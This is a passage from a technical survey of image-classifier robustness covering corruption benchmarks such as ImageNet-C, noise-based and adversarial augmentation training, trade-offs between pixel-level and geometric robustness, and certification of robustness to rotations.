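- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels of severity. The benchmark is meant to test classifiers on corruptions they haven't seen, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ones it includes.

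Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet. If E(s, c) is the error rate for corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E(s,c)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{\text{AlexNet}}(s,c)}$$

Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent, and AlexNet's are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent. The network's corruption error for fog is its total divided by AlexNet's, 250/400, or 62.5 percent. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this figure over all 15 corruptions, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and an ordinary 50-layer ResNet scored 76.7.

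A second version of the score first subtracts each network's error rate on clean pictures. By that measure, the ResNets were no more robust than AlexNet, so their lower mCE mostly reflects better accuracy on clean pictures. Both versions measure average rather than worst-case accuracy.

Scores from different papers can be hard to compare. The published ImageNet-C files are JPEGs, so every corrupted image is also slightly compressed. Ford and colleagues trained a network on Gaussian noise, and at the strongest noise level its accuracy was 57 percent on uncompressed images but 10 percent on the published files. CIFAR-10-C applies the same kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10, and researchers usually report plain accuracy or error on it.

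### Learning the worst noise

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) compared random noise with learned worst-case noise. Their method, adversarial noise training, uses a small generator network that turns random numbers into noise of a fixed length. The generator learns to raise the classifier's average loss. It learns one noise distribution and draws from it for every picture, whereas PGD computes a separate change for each picture. In the basic version, the noise at each pixel is independent of the noise at the others.

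Training alternates between the classifier and the generator. Half of each batch is clean pictures, and a fifth has noise from earlier versions of the generator, so that the classifier stays robust to that noise.

The learned noise was a much stronger attack than Gaussian noise. Fooling an ordinary ResNet-50 on the median picture took Gaussian noise of length 39.0, but learned noise of only about 16. After training with Gaussian noise, these lengths rose to 74.8 and 31.8. After adversarial noise training, they were 136.7 and 95.4, so adversarial training gave more protection than Gaussian training, even against Gaussian noise.

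The differences on ImageNet-C were smaller:

| ResNet-50 training | Clean accuracy | All of ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without the noise group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise, independent pixels | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise, neighbouring pixels linked | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| AugMix (varied random augmentation) | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

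Gaussian noise accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary training. Learning the noise added 1.7 points on the full benchmark, but only 0.6 points on blur, weather and digital corruptions. The 0.6-point gain is the fairer measure because the full benchmark includes Gaussian noise. Linking neighbouring pixels produced patterns a bit like snow and helped with the snow corruption, but it did not help on average.

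### Adversarial training with a smaller limit

Rusak and colleagues also tested a published ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ changes. Its ImageNet-C accuracy was 29.1 percent, 10 points below an ordinary network's. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) argues that such networks do badly because researchers chose the limit on pixel changes for a different purpose. On CIFAR-10-C, the usual limit of 8/255 gave 73.8 percent accuracy, slightly worse than ordinary training. A limit of 1/255 gave 82.7 percent, because the network lost much less accuracy on clean images.

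They then tuned each method separately on CIFAR-10 and on 100 ImageNet classes:

| ResNet-18 training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 corrupted | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Gaussian noise on every picture | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half the pictures | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
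| ℓ2 adversarial | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

Adversarial training helped a lot on CIFAR-10 but very little on ImageNet-100. Adding Gaussian noise to half the training images worked better on both, although this noise overlaps with the test corruptions. Kireev and colleagues tuned the methods on the test corruptions, but tuning on separate corruptions gave the same results.

The best ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 was only 0.1, while typical corruptions change a picture by more than ten times that distance. The flat-boundary formula suggests why such a small radius can still help. If training increases the distance to the boundary from 0.23 to 0.33, the error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 falls from 1 percent to about 0.04 percent.

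Training with noise on every picture has a different weakness. Noise with σ = 0.05 moves nearly every CIFAR-10 picture by about 2.8, so the network is hardly ever trained on anything closer to the original. Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained this way had its lowest loss near that noise level and a higher loss on cleaner pictures. Leaving half the pictures clean largely fixed this, and adversarial training didn't have the problem.

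### Fine detail, fog and contrast

Noise training helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain much of this pattern with spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of waves, with low frequencies making up broad areas of light and colour and high frequencies making up fine detail. Natural pictures have most of their content in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies. A network trained on noise can therefore do well by ignoring fine detail and relying more on broad areas.

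Worst-case training helps when a corruption mainly affects fine detail, as noise and many kinds of blur do. Fog and loss of contrast mostly alter broad areas. Loss of contrast moves every pixel towards the average grey, so the change is a fainter, inverted copy of the picture, with the same mix of frequencies.

| CIFAR-10 pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
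|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average over all corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy, but its mCE was 108, worse than the baseline of 100 for ordinary training. The mCE divides the error rate on each corruption by the baseline's error rate, so new errors on easy corruptions raise it sharply. On brightness changes, for example, adversarial training raised the error rate from 5 to 13 percent.

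A direct test supports the frequency account. Yin and colleagues trained a network behind a filter that removes fine detail, without adding any noise. Its average accuracy on corrupted pictures was 83.0 percent, about the same as with noise training, and the network also got worse at classifying pictures with fog or changed contrast.

The account doesn't work in reverse, however. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. In the heaviest fog, its accuracy was 46.3 percent, compared with 74.3 percent after ordinary training. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail much more easily than broad areas, which contain most of the useful information. Noise with the same frequencies as fog also doesn't look like fog.

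### The case for varied random augmentation

AutoAugment applies random combinations of simple operations, such as rotations and colour changes. An automatic search selected them to improve accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations because they overlap with the test corruptions. AutoAugment still had the highest average accuracy in their comparison, and it was more accurate than ordinary training on all but one of the corruptions.

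AugMix sends a picture through three chains of randomly chosen operations and blends the results with the original in random proportions. It usually adds a penalty for changes in the classifier's output, much like Yang and colleagues' KL penalty. In Rusak and colleagues' experiment, AugMix beat learned noise by 2.7 points on corruptions outside the noise group. DeepAugment varies pictures by redrawing them with networks whose internal calculations it randomly distorts.

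These methods need no search and raise accuracy on many kinds of corruption at once. Nobody knows in advance which corruption a classifier will meet, so finding the worst example of one kind may matter less than covering many kinds. A worst-case search can also reduce variety by repeatedly choosing similar difficult copies.

### Adding a worst-case search

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, kept AugMix's random operations but searched for the worst way to blend them:

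$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x)$$

Here cᵢ(x) is the output of chain i. The weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, and m is between 0 and 1. AugMix draws m and the weights at random, while AugMax adjusts them by gradient search to raise the loss. On ImageNet, AugMax took about 1.5 times as long to train as AugMix, and ordinary PGD training took about ten times as long.

On CIFAR-100-C, a ResNet-18 reached 48.5 percent accuracy with ordinary training, 62.7 percent with AugMix and 64.0 percent with AugMax. When AugMax's worst-case search also controlled the strength of the operations, such as the rotation angle, accuracy fell to 38.7 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that altered training images need to be both varied and difficult.

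Part of AugMax's advantage over AugMix comes from a new normalization layer. For one CIFAR-10 network, replacing AugMix with AugMax and this layer raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 89.0 to 90.7 percent. Adding only the layer to AugMix gave 89.7 percent, so the worst-case search accounts for roughly one point of the gain.

In *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) searched for the worst distortion that an image-to-image network can produce. Their method, AdA, starts from a trained network that compresses, sharpens or fills in pictures, and changes that network's parameters to raise the classifier's loss. The change to each layer is limited to a small fraction of that layer's size, about 1.5 percent in one setting, so the picture stays recognisable.

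On its own, AdA did worse than DeepAugment's random distortions. The error rate on CIFAR-10-C was 15.5 percent with the best version of AdA and 11.9 percent with DeepAugment. AdA was more useful when combined with random methods.

The table compares random augmentation alone with the same augmentation plus a worst-case method. Kireev and colleagues' method applies small worst-case changes to the pixels and to the outputs of the network's internal layers.

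| Experiment | Random augmentation | Accuracy without worst-case method | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C | AugMix | 89.1% | 92.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, ImageNet-C | AugMix | 34.6% | 35.0% |
| Kireev and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C | AugMix | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| Kireev and colleagues, ImageNet-100-C | AugMix | 59.3% | 61.1% |
| Calian and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C | AugMix and DeepAugment | 92.0% | 92.2% |

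The worst-case method helped in every row, by between 0.2 and 3 points. Calian and colleagues report a larger gain on ImageNet pictures reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, where AdA lowered mCE from 70.1 to 62.9 but also lowered clean accuracy from 71.6 to 69.3 percent. That version of AdA used four image-to-image networks, so some of the gain may come from more varied image changes rather than from the worst-case search. A comparison with random changes to the same four networks would separate the two effects.

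Searching for the worst case during training makes more difference when the test also uses worst-case changes. Wang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks with the worst-of-10 search over rotations and shifts. Accuracy was 30.3 percent with ordinary training, 54.3 percent with AugMix and 63.2 percent with AugMax. In Calian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, adding AdA to the two random methods raised accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of 2/255 from 23.2 to 50.0 percent, although it barely affected accuracy on common corruptions.

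### Corruption benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

The highest ImageNet-C scores no longer come from special training on ImageNet alone. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a large vision network that learned from unlabelled pictures. The network was more robust on ImageNet-C than all the other pretrained networks in the comparison, with only a linear classifier trained on its output.

High scores on ImageNet-C have also become harder to interpret. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that huge collections of web pictures contain blur, noise and JPEG damage, so a network trained on them may have seen the test corruptions during training. Their replacement benchmark uses six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers.

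Li and colleagues tested 58 vision networks, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and compared them with 19 people in a laboratory. Scores varied much more than on ImageNet-C, where many networks had reached a similar level. The best models matched or outperformed the best people, whereas people were clearly ahead in earlier results.

Training on web pictures doesn't guarantee robustness. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a version of CLIP averaged 25.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet-C, with 55.0 percent on brightness changes but only 13.0 percent on Gaussian noise. Adapting the model during testing raised the average to 26.3 percent. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and contrast changes.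 The models were generally not robust, but further training made them more robust without making them less useful for other tasks.

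## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to another?

Training against small pixel changes (ℓ∞ training) gives a classifier little or no protection against rotations and shifts, and can make it more vulnerable to them. In Engstrom and colleagues' grid search over rotations and shifts, ℓ∞ training lowered worst-case accuracy on MNIST from 26.0 to 1.2 percent and raised it on CIFAR-10 only from 2.8 to 6.0 percent. Robustness carries over better between some other pairs of changes, such as from ℓ∞ changes to pixel flow, which moves each pixel separately.

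The damage on MNIST came mainly from shifts. Under rotations alone, the ℓ∞-trained network was 72.0 percent accurate and the ordinary one 71.0 percent, but under shifts alone, the ℓ∞-trained network was only 34.1 percent accurate, compared with 89.8 percent for the ordinary one. Engstrom and colleagues also added ℓ∞ changes on top of rotations and shifts, and the combined loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

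*Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (Wang and Horne, 2020) found a similar pattern without attacking the network during training. It used a version of CIFAR-10 whose pictures contain mainly features that small pixel changes can't easily alter. Networks trained on these pictures resisted PGD better than networks trained on the originals, but were less robust to rotations and shifts. This was true even of networks designed to handle rotations.

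### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that such a conflict is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀, and d weak features:

$$x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$$

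Each weak feature is drawn from a bell curve with mean yη and standard deviation 1, and α is a constant. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of many is informative. With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, the sum for a positive example has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct 97.7 percent of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker who can change every value by 2η, or 0.04, can lower that mean to −200. The sum then gives the wrong answer 97.7 percent of the time. The same attacker can barely affect the strong feature, which would have to change by 2 to switch sign. An ℓ1 budget of 2, by contrast, is just enough to flip the strong feature, but it can lower the sum of the weak features only from 200 to 198.

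No classifier can resist both attacks. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features of positive examples, while the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature of negative examples. Both produce examples with the strong feature of a positive example and the weak features of a negative one. These examples have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any prediction that is right for one group is wrong for the other. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks can therefore add up to at most 100 percent, which a classifier that always predicts +1 already achieves.

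For rotations and shifts, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid and let the strong feature vary a little around y. The weak features are interchangeable, so moving them makes no difference. The attacker can only move the strong feature to one of N positions. For example, shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

A classifier can resist shifts by ignoring all N positions and using the remaining weak features, but ℓ∞ noise can reverse those. If it relies on the strong feature in its usual place, it resists the noise but fails when a shift puts a weak feature there instead. For every classifier, the error averaged over the two attacks is at least

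$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

The last term is at most a constant times 1/√N. It arises because a shift hides the strong feature without erasing it, and the feature becomes harder to detect as the number of possible positions grows.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the general lesson that robustness changes which features a classifier can use, because a feature has to remain predictive after every allowed change.

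### Training against several kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh then trained real networks against several attacks at once. Their "max" scheme runs every attack on each picture and trains on the altered copy with the highest loss. This is worst-case training on the combined perturbation set. Their "avg" scheme trains on the altered copies from all the attacks. The computation for both schemes grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

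They judged the results against networks trained for one kind of change each. On MNIST, one network resisted ℓ∞ changes on 91.4 percent of the digits and another resisted rotations and shifts on 94.6 percent. A single network that matched both could have a worst-case accuracy of at most 91.4 percent when the attacker may choose either kind of change for each picture. The table compares this limit with the accuracy they achieved:

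| Pictures | Changes | Limit from separate networks | "Max" training | "Avg" training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, or rotation and shift | 91.4% | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, or rotation and shift | 71.0% | 65.7% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 59.4% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, ℓ1 or ℓ2 | 71.8% | 52.4% | 49.9% |

Networks trained only against ℓ∞ changes reached 0.2 percent accuracy on MNIST and 8.7 percent on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could also use rotations and shifts. Networks trained against both kinds of change did much better, but still fell about 5 to 8 percentage points short of the limit. With three norms on MNIST, the shortfall was almost 20 points.

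The MNIST result with three norms has an additional cause. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network had learned to largely ignore pixel values below 0.3, the most an ℓ∞ attack could change any pixel. Most pixels in these pictures are black, so an ℓ∞ attack can't raise them past this threshold. An ℓ2 attack can raise a few pixels past it, but the gradient is close to zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so PGD can't use it to find which pixels to raise. The network's accuracy was 78.1 percent under ℓ2 PGD but only 14.0 percent under an attack that doesn't use gradients. Networks trained on all three norms also learned to ignore low pixel values. Robustness can therefore seem to carry over to another kind of change only because the attack failed to find changes that fool the network.

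Robustness also carries over unevenly between norms. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ1-trained network was 53.4 percent accurate under ℓ∞ changes, while the ℓ∞-trained network was 16.4 percent accurate under ℓ1 changes. *Generalist++* (2025) still lists inconsistent robustness across norms among the main problems of adversarial training.

### A small rotation plus a little noise

An attacker might also combine two kinds of change in one picture. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that use a fraction β of the allowed rotation and shift and a fraction 1 − β of the allowed ℓ∞ noise. With β = 1/2 on CIFAR-10, the attacker can rotate a picture by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels and change each pixel value by up to 2/255. Such attacks lowered the accuracy of the "max" networks from 83.8 to 62.6 percent on MNIST and from 65.7 to 56.0 percent on CIFAR-10.

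Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy much less, from 61.1 to 58.0 percent. For a linear classifier, mixing two norms gives the attacker no advantage, because each attack lowers the margin in proportion to its budget. If a full ℓ∞ budget lowers the margin by 1.0 and a full ℓ1 budget lowers it by 0.8, half of each lowers it by 0.9, less than the ℓ∞ attack alone.

Rotations and shifts don't scale in this way. In the artificial task, the attacker looks for a position where a weak feature happens to contradict the label strongly. The lowest of 50 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 25 is 1.97 below it, so halving the number of positions reduces the damage only slightly. If the two full attacks are equally strong, and half the shift budget does 90 percent of the damage while half the noise budget does 50 percent, the mixture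 does 1.4 times as much damage as either full attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, under mild conditions, the mixture is strictly stronger against linear classifiers in their task.

### How far the proof applies to real pictures

The artificial task is much simpler than real data, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that results on such tasks don't show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Their own results are far better than the theorem allows for the artificial task. On CIFAR-10, the "avg" network averaged 73.0 percent accuracy over ℓ∞ attacks and rotations and shifts, whereas always giving the same answer would score 10 percent. Photographs must therefore contain features that survive both kinds of change.

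Some of the remaining shortfall comes from training. Rotations and shifts leave black edges, so a simple program could send pictures with such edges to the network trained on those changes and all others to the ℓ∞-trained network. This would give an average accuracy of about 77 percent, but the "avg" network didn't learn anything equivalent.

The CIFAR-10 networks trained on several attacks also reached 100 percent accuracy on the training pictures, so they could meet both requirements there but not on new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorized more because they couldn't find features robust to both kinds of change. If so, more training data might narrow the gap, as it reduced the loss of clean accuracy in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments.

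### Random rotations at any angle

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?* (2021), studied random rotations instead of worst-case ones. In their artificial task, the strong feature is at the centre of the picture, so rotation doesn't move it. It matches the label with probability p. The weak features form a pattern that rotation rearranges. Let S be a classifier's accuracy after a random rotation and A its accuracy under ℓ∞ noise that can reverse the weak features. Their theorem amounts to

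$$A + \frac{1-p}{p}\,S \le 1$$

The conflict weakens as p, the probability that the strong feature is right, increases. When p is 60 percent, a classifier with 97 percent accuracy after rotation can have at most 35 percent accuracy under noise. When p is 95 percent, that limit rises to 94.9 percent, so the conflict almost disappears. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has accuracy p on both measures, whereas in Tramèr and Boneh's task no feature resists both attacks.

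Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary and rotation-equivariant networks on CIFAR-10 with random rotations, widening the range in steps from 0 to 180 degrees. Wider ranges made the networks more consistent under rotation but less robust to ℓ∞ changes, and reduced the average distance to the nearest error. Conversely, adversarial training with larger ℓ∞ limits made the networks less consistent under rotations and shifts. Kamath and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet.

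The loss of ℓ∞ robustness from rotation training matters little in practice, because none of those networks had adversarial training. At the usual limit of 8/255, their accuracy was close to zero with or without rotations. The conflict is more important when a network needs both properties, so Kamath and colleagues compared ways of combining them:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy after a random rotation of up to 180° |
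|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| PGD | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| PGD on randomly rotated pictures | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| PGD, then random rotations | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Random rotations, then PGD | 81.0% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Gradual increase in both | 65.0% | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Random rotations, then gradual increase in both | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

Training for one kind of robustness and then the other failed because the network lost the first. The gradual method, called CuSP, attacks randomly rotated pictures and makes the task harder each time the learning rate falls. In the version shown, rotations widen from 120 to 150 then 180 degrees, while the ℓ∞ limit grows from 2/255 to 4/255 then 8/255.

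CuSP gave higher accuracy on clean pictures, after rotation and under PGD than training with PGD on fully rotated pictures from the start. Most of the gain in clean accuracy and accuracy after rotation came from increasing the noise gradually. Increasing only the noise gradually, with the full range of rotations throughout, gave 62.2 percent clean accuracy and 61.1 percent after rotation. CuSP was still much less accurate under PGD than a network trained only against PGD, and much less accurate after rotation than a network trained only on rotations.

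### Pixel flow behaves differently from rotation

"Spatial" robustness isn't a single property. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, tested networks separately on rotations and shifts and on pixel flow. In their experiments, PGD training on pixel values made networks more robust to pixel flow but less robust to rotations and shifts. The CIFAR-10 scores below are accuracies averaged over several attack strengths:

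| Training | Pixel changes | Pixel flow | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8% | 9.3% | 57.3% |
| PGD on pixel values | 70.2% | 72.3% | 18.9% |
| Pixel flow combined with rotation and shift | 12.1% | 83.6% | 41.0% |
| "Max" | 52.0% | 85.3% | 40.1% |
| "Avg" | 49.7% | 79.9% | 65.0% |
| Pareto | 51.7% | 80.4% | 66.4% |

The pattern also held on MNIST and on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes. To explain it, Sun and colleagues mapped how strongly each pixel influences the network's classification. Networks trained on pixel changes or pixel flow relied mainly on object outlines, while those trained on rotations and shifts used pixels across the picture. This difference in features fits the results, but the maps don't prove that it causes them.

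The evidence is stronger for pixel flow than for rotation, because Sun and colleagues searched for bad rotations with gradients, a method that can rank networks in the wrong order. In Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, gradient search made the ℓ∞-trained network look much less robust than the ordinary one (33.2 percent compared with 62.7), although it was slightly more robust under grid search. Adversarial training may make gradient search work better. This could also explain why, in the table, the network trained on pixel flow and rotations did worse against rotations than the ordinary network.

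*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) confirms that ℓ∞ training helps against pixel flow, but finds that training on pixel flow gives almost no robustness to ℓ∞ changes. An ℓ∞-trained network had 43.5 percent accuracy under pixel flow, while a network trained on pixel flow had 1.5 percent under ℓ∞ changes.

Sun and colleagues' Pareto training combines the ordinary loss with the losses under the three attacks. A result is Pareto optimal if improving any measure would make another worse. Before each update, the method chooses weights that keep the four weighted losses close together while reaching a target level for the three attack losses. At moderate attack strength, it did only slightly better than "avg" training. When training used a stronger pixel attack, clean accuracy was 56.4 percent for the "avg" network and 82.6 percent for one Pareto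 network. That Pareto network also did better under rotations and shifts (66.6 percent compared with 51.4), but worse under pixel changes (53.7 percent compared with 64.1).

### Colour, rotation and noise in sequence

Real pictures can differ in colour, angle and sharpness at the same time. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies up to six changes one after another: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and ℓ∞ noise. Its attack uses a gradient search to set the strength of each change.

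The order in which the changes are applied affects the result. If a pixel has the value 0.4, a brightness change adds 0.2 and a contrast change multiplies by 1.5, then adding first gives 0.9, while multiplying first gives 0.8. The attack therefore also searches for the most harmful order. It gives each change a weight for each place in the sequence, adjusts the weights to raise the loss on a blended picture, and then converts them into a definite order. For an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, using this order instead of a random one lowered accuracy with all six changes applied from 10.8 to 3.7 percent.

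Hsiung and colleagues then took ℓ∞-trained networks and trained them further on the composed changes, because starting from scratch was unstable. The results for a 50-layer ResNet are:

| Pictures | Training | Clean accuracy | Colour, light and rotation changes | The same changes with ℓ∞ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
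| CIFAR-10 | Composed changes | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.1% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 62.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | Composed changes | 60.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

Training on the composed changes gave by far the best accuracy under attack, although 21.8 percent under all six changes is still low. ℓ∞ training alone made both networks less accurate under changes in colour, light and angle. On ImageNet, this is partly because the ℓ∞-trained network was already less accurate on clean images. Under hue changes alone, the ordinary network lost 25 points (from 76.1 to 50.9 percent) and the ℓ∞-trained network lost 24 (from 62.4 to 38.1). On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞-trained network lost more points than the ordinary one under the composed changes, so its lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the whole difference.

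The leaderboard for ℓ∞ robustness is also a poor guide to robustness under combined changes. Hsiung and colleagues ranked ten leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench by their robustness to AutoAttack and to the team's own attack. The correlation between the two rankings was below 0.4, which is hard to distinguish from no relationship with only ten models.

### Changes absent from training

Developers can't list every change that a classifier will encounter. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested networks on six attacks kept out of training: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, JPEG-like distortion, fog, snow and Gabor noise (patterns of fine stripes). An attacker adjusts details such as the brightness of each snowflake to cause errors.

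A network's score for an attack compares its accuracy with that of the best network trained against that attack. A score of 100 means they are equal. Kang and colleagues trained 50-layer ResNets on 100 ImageNet classes:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score under ℓ∞ changes | Average score under the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, limit 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
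| ℓ∞, limit 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, radius 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, larger limits | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Some robustness carried over. ℓ2 training raised the average score from 14.0 to 50.7 and helped against every unseen attack except fog. But stronger ℓ∞ training eventually made networks worse against the unseen attacks, even as their ℓ∞ score kept improving. A developer who measured only ℓ∞ robustness would have missed the decline. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes together took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and added only 0.2 points.

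AugMix, which uses only random alterations, raised the average score of a different ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2. This is much less than ℓ2 training achieved, but AugMix didn't lower clean accuracy.

In a later version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues introduced 18 new attacks and chose eight attacks as their main test, including wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons and pixelation. On full ImageNet, average accuracy under the eight attacks was 1.6 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50, 10.0 percent after ℓ∞ training with a limit of 8/255, and 13.9 percent after ℓ2 training. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network without adversarial training, scored 19.2 percent, although its accuracy under ℓ∞ changes was zero. A network can therefore have some robustness to other attacks without resisting ℓ∞ changes.

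Neither version of the benchmark includes whole-picture rotations or shifts. Elastic warping is closer to pixel flow than to either of these, so good results on it are consistent with the conflict between robustness to ℓ∞ changes and robustness to rotations.

Researchers have more recently looked for the kinds of training that help most widely. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that training on Gabor noise improved robustness to norm-based attacks and elastic warping, and that ℓ1 training helped against geometric and weather changes. Training on JPEG distortion reduced robustness to other attacks the most, and training on wood-grain patterns particularly reduced robustness to common corruptions. In the 2025 experiments on pixel flow, an ℓ∞-trained network averaged 61.7 percent accuracy over twelve attacks, but classified only 13.2 percent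 of the pictures correctly under all twelve.

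## Can robustness to shifts and rotations be proved?

Researchers can prove robustness to shifts and rotations for some pictures, but the results depend heavily on the network and the change. On ImageNet, *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) guaranteed correct answers for 30.4 percent of pictures under every rotation of up to 30 degrees, and for 70.0 percent under brightness changes of up to 40 percent. These guarantees come from a vote over many noisy or altered copies of the picture. A second method calculates limits on every pixel. Its guarantees don't depend on chance, but it has so far worked mainly on smaller networks and pictures.

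### Why a grid search isn't a proof

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee, for one picture, that no member of its perturbation set changes the label. Whole-pixel shifts are easy to certify by running the classifier on every one, since there are only 49 shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction.

Angles are continuous, so no finite list covers them all. A classifier can be right at 10 and 12 degrees but wrong at 10.7. Checking a grid of angles would be enough if the classifier's scores couldn't change too quickly between grid points. Suppose the correct label leads by 0.8 at both 10 and 12 degrees. If the lead can change by at most 0.5 per degree, it is still at least 0.3 at 11 degrees, and the classifier is right throughout the interval. If the lead can change by 2 per degree, the classifier may be wrong somewhere in between. Nobody knows a useful limit on this rate for large networks,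 which is why GeoRobust's search gives no proof either.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. The true worst-case accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under a search.

### Two lines around every pixel

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, calculate limits that hold for every angle θ in a range. Their system, DeepG, encloses the value of each pixel i between two straight lines:

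$$a_i\theta + b_i \ \le\ x'_i(\theta)\ \le\ c_i\theta + d_i$$

They illustrate the method with one pixel of an MNIST digit and rotations from 0 to 45 degrees, or 0 to 0.785 radians. DeepG finds the lower line in three steps:

1. Calculate the pixel's value at a few random angles, and find the line that stays below these values with the smallest average gap. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best line is 1.07 − 0.90θ.
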